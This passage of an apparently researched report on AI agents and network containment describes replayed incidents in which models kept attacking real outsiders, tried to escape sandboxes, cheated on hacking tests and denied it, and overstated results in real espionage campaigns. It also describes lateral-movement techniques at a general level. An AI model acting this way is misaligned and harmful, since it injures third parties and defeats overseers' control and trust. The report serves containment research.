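The other models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When shown a registration record indicating that the business was years old, it still acted against the site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator reduced it to zero. The research model had stopped of its own accord in the original run, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within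 ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When it had a command for abandoning a broken task and a promise of no penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment for AISI, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents that work for a long time periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 received just before it submitted code to the GitHub project, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real person. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued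 in 3 of 25 replays.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, where one unambiguous line stopped the model from using the original route. The position of the warning may explain part of the difference, because AISI placed its statements inside a long summary, while Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next step. Both experiments are also limited because they start partway through a run, when the model has already done much of the work towards an attack, so they are better evidence of whether it will stop than of whether it would start.

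### Simulated tests from the beginning

Both organisations built new tests to measure how often models would start. In these tests, an AI system simulates the computers and the outside world. AISI ran eight models through 100 scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay out of scope, a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, and a set of tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

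| Share of runs in which the model... | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| tried to cross the sandbox boundary (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| attacked the simulated Hugging Face (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

The sandbox test is the most relevant to containment. Anthropic gave agents tasks from ordinary software engineering, data and machine-learning work, and system administration, and measured whether they would try to escape without being told to escape or attack anything. Marchand and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether agents could escape when instructed to. Mythos 5 tried to escape in more than half of Anthropic's runs, although the boundary was simulated and the tasks were impossible without crossing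 it. The rate in everyday use should be far lower, because most everyday tasks can be done inside the sandbox.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for an older model, Sonnet 4.6. The two later models still have much lower rates than Mythos 5.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of Anthropic's hacking exercises, but tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of AISI's scenarios. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity or deceiving a person, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 behaved much worse than its successors in both tests, and that comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

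The reason the successors did better is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended. The newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, so they may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, every model that did serious harm had first written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's scenarios, but it stated in 89% of runs that the computer responses were fabricated. These test results could therefore differ from what the same models would do on a real network.

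When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did not complete an attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model with Mythos 5's inclinations would therefore probably attack more often.

None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating in training makes such attacks more likely, but it cannot show that this happened at OpenAI.

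### The dispute over fault

One explanation for these incidents is that the tests were badly set up. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It had told the models that they had no internet access and instructed them to break into something, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* makes a similar argument about AISI, that testers can easily set a model up to run an attack and that restricting internet access is the first line of defence.

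Some later experiments support this explanation. Opus 4.7 stopped when somebody told it it had no permission, and the research model gave up when it had a way to. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. At AISI, a mistake in the prompt led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

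The opposing view is that a model should stay within its task even when a boundary fails, and by September Anthropic had moved much of the way towards it. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. After the replays, it concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that all the models Anthropic had studied closely had been reckless to some degree. In July it had been reassured that its newest model stopped on its own, but the replays suggested that this was mostly luck.

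Anthropic's revised view deserves more weight than its original one because it rests on more evidence and went against the company's commercial interest. In July, Anthropic attributed the harm mainly to a configuration error; in September, it also blamed the models it sells. It went further the next month. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic's findings on the AISI incident describe severe overreach and dishonesty.

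AISI's incident is the better test of the two positions because AISI had intended its agents to have internet access. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not specifically forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, agents attacked outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain the attacks.

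Models can also break rules that are clear. In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its hacking tests, which it defined as taking a shortcut to a goal through an out-of-scope or forbidden action. The tasks had clear rules and a defined route to the solution, according to The Decoder, yet all five models cheated in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked, the models often failed to admit it. Most of this cheating would not count as leaving a sandbox or a network segment, but it shows that a written rule alone does not reliably keep an agent within its task.

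Anthropic could have changed the model's persistence as well as the open connection, which makes it even harder to tell whether the test or the model was at fault. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable and partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

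UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that the model's failings contributed, but says a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. That is the right priority for containment planning. Better training might have prevented most of these incidents, but nobody can yet verify in advance that it has worked. Blocking the connection would have prevented all of them unless the agents had found a way around the block, which they didn't need to do in any of these tests.

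## How far agents get in simulated networks

The agents at AISI that attacked outsiders in July 2026 had been assigned to attack cyber ranges. Ranges are also the best source of figures on how well agents move through a network, because testers can run the same attack repeatedly and measure a success rate, which incident reports can't provide.

The designers of a range usually build a network of machines and services and plant weaknesses in it, arranged so that exploiting one lets an attacker reach the next. AISI says it uses weaknesses common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. The agent gets a starting point inside the network and an objective, such as copying certain data or disrupting equipment. Like a contained agent, it does not have to choose a victim or break in from outside. As in Marchand and colleagues' tests, though, the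 agent has instructions to attack, so its score measures its ability to attack, not whether it would do so without being told.

The simplest way to grade a run is to hide a flag at the end of the attack and check whether the agent found it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about such tests, points out that this gives only a pass or a fail. Testers therefore also divide the attack into checkpoints, and have people or other AI models read the logs to see where the agent got stuck.

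### The Last Ones and its successors

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company's network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Recent models can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

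| Range | Network | Defences | Notable result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, 32 steps | Few | Opus 5 finished 8 of 10 attempts (July) |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Few | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts (May) |
| Doing Life | Small company, 23 steps | Antivirus on every machine, signed traffic, no outdated protocols | Opus 5 reached step 22, and no model had finished (July) |
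| Zero Energy | More secure network, no planted route | Stronger controls than in The Last Ones | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run (December) |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three of Mythos Preview's attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, just over half.

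An agent can visit four subnets with three crossings, so most of the 32 steps it takes on average must be something else, such as exploring, collecting credentials or gaining rights on a machine.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With samples this small, a gap this large in favour of the newer Mythos Preview would turn up about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good (by Fisher's exact test). The improvement was probably real, though, because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

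Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose that every step of The Last Ones is equally hard and that an agent completes each one with probability q, whatever happened before. It then finishes the whole attack with probability

q^32.

An agent that finishes 30% of its attempts needs a per-step success rate of q ≈ 96.3%, while one that finishes 60% needs q ≈ 98.4%. Raising q by about two percentage points therefore doubles the completion rate. In practice the steps are not equally hard, and agents tend to stall at particular ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse its logs, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain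 a long plan.

Success on single tasks doesn't reliably predict success on these long attacks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest single hacking tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Each task was estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. With 40 times as many tokens, it failed at least 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones.

In July, AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them.

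In Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52% of trials, against 88% for Mythos 5. Yet the two did about equally well on The Last Ones. This suggests that skill at writing exploits is not what limits an agent in a weakly defended network. That is consistent with Verizon's and Mandiant's finding that intruders who are inside a network rely heavily on credentials and ordinary remote access.

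For the same reason, a system card is incomplete without a range test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports four tests of hacking ability, all of which involve finding or exploiting flaws in individual programs. Mythos 5.1 did very well on them, producing working Firefox exploits in 98% of trials. Anthropic nevertheless placed it in the lower of two risk tiers, for models that still need human input to complete large-scale operations, while noting that it was getting closer to the higher one. The higher tier is for models that can run a whole operation alone, and the four tests provide little direct evidence of whether Mythos 5.1 can do so.

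Results on Cooling Tower are harder to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so its failure did not show how well it handles industrial equipment. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5, though newer models, finished none and completed fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview. Opus 5 found at most three of the range's five flags.

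### The missing defences

In April, AISI said its ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders, had little defensive software, and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. An agent in The Last Ones would therefore face no penalty for logging in at odd times, the kind of activity that exposed CISA's red team.

Doing Life adds some of the missing defences. Every machine has antivirus software, administrators have turned off outdated protocols, and machines must sign their traffic cryptographically so that nobody can alter it on the way. By July 2026 no model had finished all 23 steps. In their best attempts, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached step 21 and Opus 5 reached step 22, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than the other two.

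AISI concluded that models can follow a planted path through a small network with baseline security. The basic defences may have made the attack less reliable, but they did not stop it early. The range records detections, but no one acts on them.

CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated operations built by Irregular, does include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the agent. Anthropic found average success rates of 47% for Mythos 5 and 34% for Opus 5 on nine of its challenges. Both are lower than Opus 5's 80% on The Last Ones, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the defenders.

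### A range without a planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. AISI developed its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber security. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route through it. Both models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it.

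This is the most important range result for containment. The builders of Zero Energy tried to make a more secure network, and two models found ways through it that the builders had not intended. In the earlier ranges, an agent could succeed only by using a path somebody had put there, so a defender could reasonably argue that a carefully built network would not have one. On a smaller scale, Marchand and colleagues' benchmark also turned out to have unintended exits, four in total.

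The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to solve Zero Energy. It was also one of the two models behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, although few of the agents involved ran on it. A score of zero on a hard range is therefore no reason to consider a model safe on a working network, which may be less secure.

### Lateral movement in a Windows network

A few studies examine movement between machines more closely. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested five models from late 2025 on an isolated Windows domain with segmented subnets and a separate server network.

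The simpler of the two simulated attacks has nine steps. The agent starts on a workstation where an administrator is still logged in. It has to obtain the administrator's credential, use it to reach another machine, read a protected file there and clean up. The harder attack has ten steps and several moves between machines. The agent starts on a jump server, recovers a password from a protected archive, reuses it on a workstation, and then exploits a shared folder on the domain controller that it should not have been able to change. A separate credential for each machine would have interrupted this attack midway, and correct permissions on the folder would have interrupted it near the end.

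Each model worked in three ways: with an expert's list of steps, with a list it wrote itself, and with only the objective and a description of its starting point. In the third, fully autonomous case, it first drew up an attack graph of the network's machines, accounts and permissions. The table compares this case with the expert's list. DeepSeek V3.2, the fifth model, completed one step of the simpler attack with the expert's list and could not run autonomously.

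| Model | Simpler attack, expert's plan | Simpler attack, autonomous | Harder attack, expert's plan | Harder attack, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

The autonomous scores have different totals because each agent chose its own tasks, so 16 of 20 and 9 of 9 can't be compared directly. All the figures come from each model's best run, so they are upper limits for this set-up, not typical results. Even Sonnet 4.5's best autonomous run on the simpler attack did not reach the protected file.

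Three of the five models could carry out all of the simpler attack when they had a plan. They therefore had the individual skills, but they mostly failed to combine them without a plan. Mamun and colleagues compare the agents to junior staff who follow explicit instructions.

The logs show that agents often lost track of what they had already done, and repeated steps or retried failed actions with only superficial changes. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 tried 15 times to get a single administrator credential and used about 260,000 tokens without succeeding.

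Credentials caused the most trouble. In another run, Sonnet 4.5 searched unsuccessfully for credentials for 29 minutes, then continued as if it had administrator rights. It tried an old password on a new machine, which rejected it, and the run ended short of the goal. Opus 4.5 also sometimes assumed that it had a valid credential after every attempt to get one had failed. Separate credentials put an intruder in this situation, which was a barrier in these runs.

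Agents also mistook partial results for success. If a command ran without an error, an agent might assume it had worked and move on. The AI judge that graded the runs used the same underlying model as the agent and could make the same mistake. The researchers checked all its verdicts by hand only for the runs with an expert's plan.

Some failures were unrelated to the network's security. Agents wrote commands with faulty syntax, tried to download files from outdated addresses, and hit a provider's limit on requests. A better agent would get past most of these obstacles, so they should not reassure a defender.

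One run shows why step counts can mislead. Opus 4.5 planned 20 tasks for the simpler attack and completed 19. It failed to get the administrator's credential, which the attack was supposed to depend on, but it read the protected file by a different route. Securing only that credential would not have protected the file.

These results are also old for this field. No run in the table used more than about 1.3 million tokens, roughly an eightieth of what AISI allows for one attempt at a range. The study is better evidence of where agents tend to fail than of how often current agents fail.

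### Depth, information and network size

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ranges automatically in order to test many of them. It combined 239 publicly known software flaws into 287 attack chains. Each chain runs through three layers of a company network: an outer zone, an internal network for applications, and a network for data. Each layer has one vulnerable machine, and an agent can reach the next layer only through the machine it has taken over. Because each layer is a separate segment, this is a cleaner measure of crossing boundaries than the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

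The researchers set up each chain in networks of four sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges. Four models each had one attempt at each range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the main test, the agent received a map of the network, a list of the target services and their known flaws, and any credentials it needed. It had to work out for itself how to exploit the flaws.

| Model | Broke into the outer layer | Got through all three layers | Got through all three with only an address and a goal |
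|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

Among the runs that got into the outer layer, between 24.5% (Kimi K3) and 47% (GPT-5.6 Luna) failed further in. Jiang and colleagues call this a gap in sustaining an attack. But the deeper layers do not seem to have been harder than the first. Kimi K3 got through the outer layer in 74% of runs, and from there it got through each of the next two layers about 87% of the time:

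0.74 × 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.56.

The same pattern holds for the other three models. It may partly be a selection effect, because runs that get past the first layer are more likely to be on easier ranges. But agents fail mainly because they have to succeed three times in a row. Each additional boundary helps the defender even when an agent can usually cross it, unless crossing one makes the next trivial, as a shared password would.

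Information made a larger difference than depth. When Kimi K3 knew only its goal and the address of the entry machine, it finished 15.4% of the ranges. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%, while adding the services, flaws and credentials raised it to 55.7%. The agents therefore had more difficulty knowing what to do to the machines than knowing where they were.

According to the researchers' records, Kimi K3 broke into at least one layer in 46% of runs when given only the address and the goal, but only about a third of those runs went on to finish. With full information, about three quarters of the runs that broke into a layer finished. So in many of the low-information runs, the agent had a foothold but did not find, or could not use, an existing route onward within the hour.

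A contained agent would normally start with little information, but it may have much more than an hour and may have other agents to work with. OpenAI's agents learned about their package server over weeks and left notes for one another, so the low-information scores probably underestimate how far a group of agents could get with that much time.

The size of the network had a smaller effect. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and the typical number of actions it took rose from 104 to 177. Agents spent time on irrelevant machines, and the time limit may explain some of the fall in success, because GLM-5.2's median run on the largest networks took the full 60 minutes.

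GPT-5.6 Luna's scores are hard to interpret because the researchers counted refusals and early stops as failures. Its median run lasted 27 minutes, compared with at least 45 for the other models, so it often stopped before its time ran out.

### From a range to a real network

Nearly every range has a path through it because somebody made sure of that. Jiang and colleagues built 1,840 candidate ranges and kept only the 62% in which an agent with full instructions could complete the attack. A range score is thus the probability that an agent finds and uses a path, given that one exists. For a real network, the probability of a crossing is

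P(a path exists) × P(the agent uses it, if it exists).

Ranges estimate the second factor but not the first, which breach statistics and government tests don't supply either. The first factor can be low at a well-guarded boundary, such as the one around the industrial network that CISA's red team never got into. Zero Energy suggests that it is higher than designers expect, but that evidence comes from a single network.

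Ranges also have fewer machines than real networks, and nobody depends on them for ordinary work. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, while Hugging Face's private network alone put 181 devices within the agents' reach. A real network is full of people and programs doing ordinary work, so someone may notice when an agent breaks something. At OpenAI, the package server's outage led staff to the agents' unauthorised account.

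Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to get further with more. Testers also count each attempt separately, whereas an attacker needs only one success. The formula used earlier for credentials applies here too. If each attempt succeeds with probability 30%, as for the first version of Mythos Preview, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of ten succeeds with probability

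1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

Attempts are cheap as well. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs with any of them would cost less than $1,000. (The cheapest of these models also got the least far.)

As with credentials, the attempts may not be independent. If an agent lacks the skill for one obstacle, the tenth attempt will fail at the same place as the first. Up to July, every attempt at Doing Life, by any model, stopped before the last step. Repetition helps most when an agent fails only some of the time, for example because it mistypes a command or forgets to try a credential. Many of the failures that Mamun and colleagues recorded were of this sort, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection in a network where agents can keep trying and nobody is watching.

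## Agents in working networks: authorised tests and an espionage campaign

Working networks, unlike most ranges, have no path planted for the agent to find, so agents' behaviour in them is a useful check on range scores. Two groups of researchers have tested agents on real systems with the owners' permission, and investigators have described how spies and criminals used agents without permission. In all of these cases, as in the ranges, people told the agents to attack.

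### AISI's attack on its own cloud platform

In July 2026, AISI published the results of a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to attack a staging copy of the platform its researchers work on. A staging copy is a complete working version on which engineers try out changes. This one was separate from the platform in daily use and held no real data, but it had the same defences, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* refers to the flaws as being in "live systems", even though the target was the staging copy.

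The simulated attacker started with a command line on a developer's virtual machine and the rights of an ordinary researcher. It aimed to gain further rights, reach other researchers' data or copy credentials out. Its starting position was close to that of a contained agent, although a well-contained agent would have fewer rights.

AISI tried three methods. A coding agent read the platform's source code and listed possible weaknesses, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model interactively and approved each action. Together, the models found faulty access controls, infrastructure misconfigurations, ways to gain extra privileges, and weaknesses in the software supply chain.

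The most important finding was a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to move laterally and get into other users' workloads and data, without any action by the victims. Both the autonomous agent and the researcher-led model found it, and one model did so for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

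This is some evidence about how likely it is that a path exists, which ranges can't estimate. AISI specialises in testing how well models attack networks, yet its own platform had a path that nobody had planted or noticed. But this adds only one more network, and organisations that find nothing have less reason to publish. AISI also doesn't say whether the five steps crossed a firewall or only a boundary between permissions.

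Many of the models' other reports were noise, though AISI gives no count. Reading the source code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design compromises. In other cases, another part of the code already prevented the problem, and the model had not checked. A second model filtered some of the reports, and engineers then compared the findings with the code and the running system. Because of this checking, reading the source code took more staff time than any other method.

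A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't say whether the advanced system detected the five-step path, and it describes no attempt to stop an agent during an attack.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers, who attack systems on their owners' behalf to find weaknesses. The target was a much larger network, a large university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Seven of its 12 subnets were public, and five were accessible only through a VPN.

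The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longer agent runs. They tested six existing agent set-ups and their own new one, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their reports. One version ran on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Valid findings earned points for severity and for how hard they were to find and exploit.

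| Tester | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. The remaining three existing set-ups found nothing, as two refused the task and one stalled while exploring the network. The samples are too small for a statistical test, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

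Seven of the 22 reports from the two versions of ARTEMIS were invalid or duplicates, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default credentials, but the server had rejected them and sent it back to the login page. Mamun and colleagues saw similar mistakes about credentials in their simulated Windows network.

People did better than ARTEMIS with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a web page meant for remote administration. ARTEMIS examined the same kind of page, reported some minor faults and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an older server that the professionals gave up on. The server used outdated encryption, which the agents' command-line tools accepted but the professionals' browsers did not.

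Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that it had missed but people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it had more trouble noticing weaknesses than exploiting them. Jiang and colleagues' agents also did much better when they knew which flaws to look for.

The difference most relevant to containment is that, after finding a weakness, the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it immediately. The scoring may have encouraged immediate reporting, because it rewarded testers for the flaws they found, not for how far they moved through the network.

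The researchers did not measure movement between subnets, and none of the titles of ARTEMIS's 15 valid reports describes such movement. The researchers had provided VPN access to the private subnets, so reaching them was no achievement in itself. The mixed version submitted two reports about getting from one system to others. One claimed access to a database through a shared folder, and the other to several systems with a reused credential. The reviewers rejected both reports, which were that version's only invalid ones. A professional's report of a credential reused across several systems was valid.

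The university had firewalls on individual machines and required intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. But its IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the scores do not measure what an agent can do against defenders who respond.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

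The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Claude then explored each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared exploits. An operator had to approve the move from exploration to exploitation. After a break-in, Claude collected credentials, moved between systems, and sorted the data it found by its value to an intelligence service. Operators approved the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement and made the final decision about what data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

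Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain what counts as a unit of work. The human operators made the most consequential decisions.

Inside a victim's network, Claude collected credentials from internal services and certificates from configuration files. It tried them on databases, logging systems, container registries and internal APIs, and worked out which credential gave access to which systems. Trying a credential on many systems makes at least one success more likely, as in the earlier calculation. Anthropic doesn't say which of these systems were in separate segments, or whether any firewall stopped Claude.

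Claude also frequently overstated its results. It sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), some outside researchers disputed the account because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. Outsiders therefore had no way to check the intrusions or the 80–90% estimate.

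The objection is fair but doesn't show that the account is wrong. The group mostly used publicly available tools, which leave fewer distinctive files than custom malware, though the addresses it attacked from would still have been useful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how readers saw Claude, and its report recommends using AI for defence. The campaign is reasonable evidence that an agent can carry out much of an intrusion, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent can get through network boundaries.

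Few of the attackers whom Anthropic caught used its models in this way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop malicious tools or similar capabilities, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because its operators had connected Claude to ordinary attack tools, which let Claude go from one stage to the next without a person running each command. The 832 accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic selected those with enough detail to classify.

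### Better-documented cases in 2026

The breach of Mexican government systems that MITRE has added to ATT&CK left much better evidence. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies. The security company Gambit Security recovered records from the attacker's servers. Check Point Research reports that these contained 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands executed by AI. That is about five commands per prompt, so the attacker was giving instructions fairly often. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code accounted for about 75% of the remote commands.

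The attacker chose the victims and used the models to help plan a route through their systems. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes a Gambit executive who said that ChatGPT's reports specified which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

In January 2026, as part of the campaign, the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey and had Claude explore it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly AI-written scripts. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the utility's industrial control systems, and recognised its importance. The attacker had not asked it to look for control systems, according to SecurityWeek's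 *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

The server's management page required a single password. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing, but every guess failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

The segmentation was incomplete, since a machine in the office network could open the management page. The Ukrainian electricity companies had a similar weakness in 2015, but the attackers there had valid credentials. In Monterrey, the password appears to have stopped the agent. A second login step or a firewall rule limiting access to a few administrators' machines would have made the utility less dependent on the password.

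Dragos concludes that utilities need firewalls and passwords but also need to monitor traffic inside their control networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, but SANS and E-ISAC gave similar advice after the Ukrainian attack. Dragos also plays down the more alarming interpretation of its findings, saying it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial systems autonomously.

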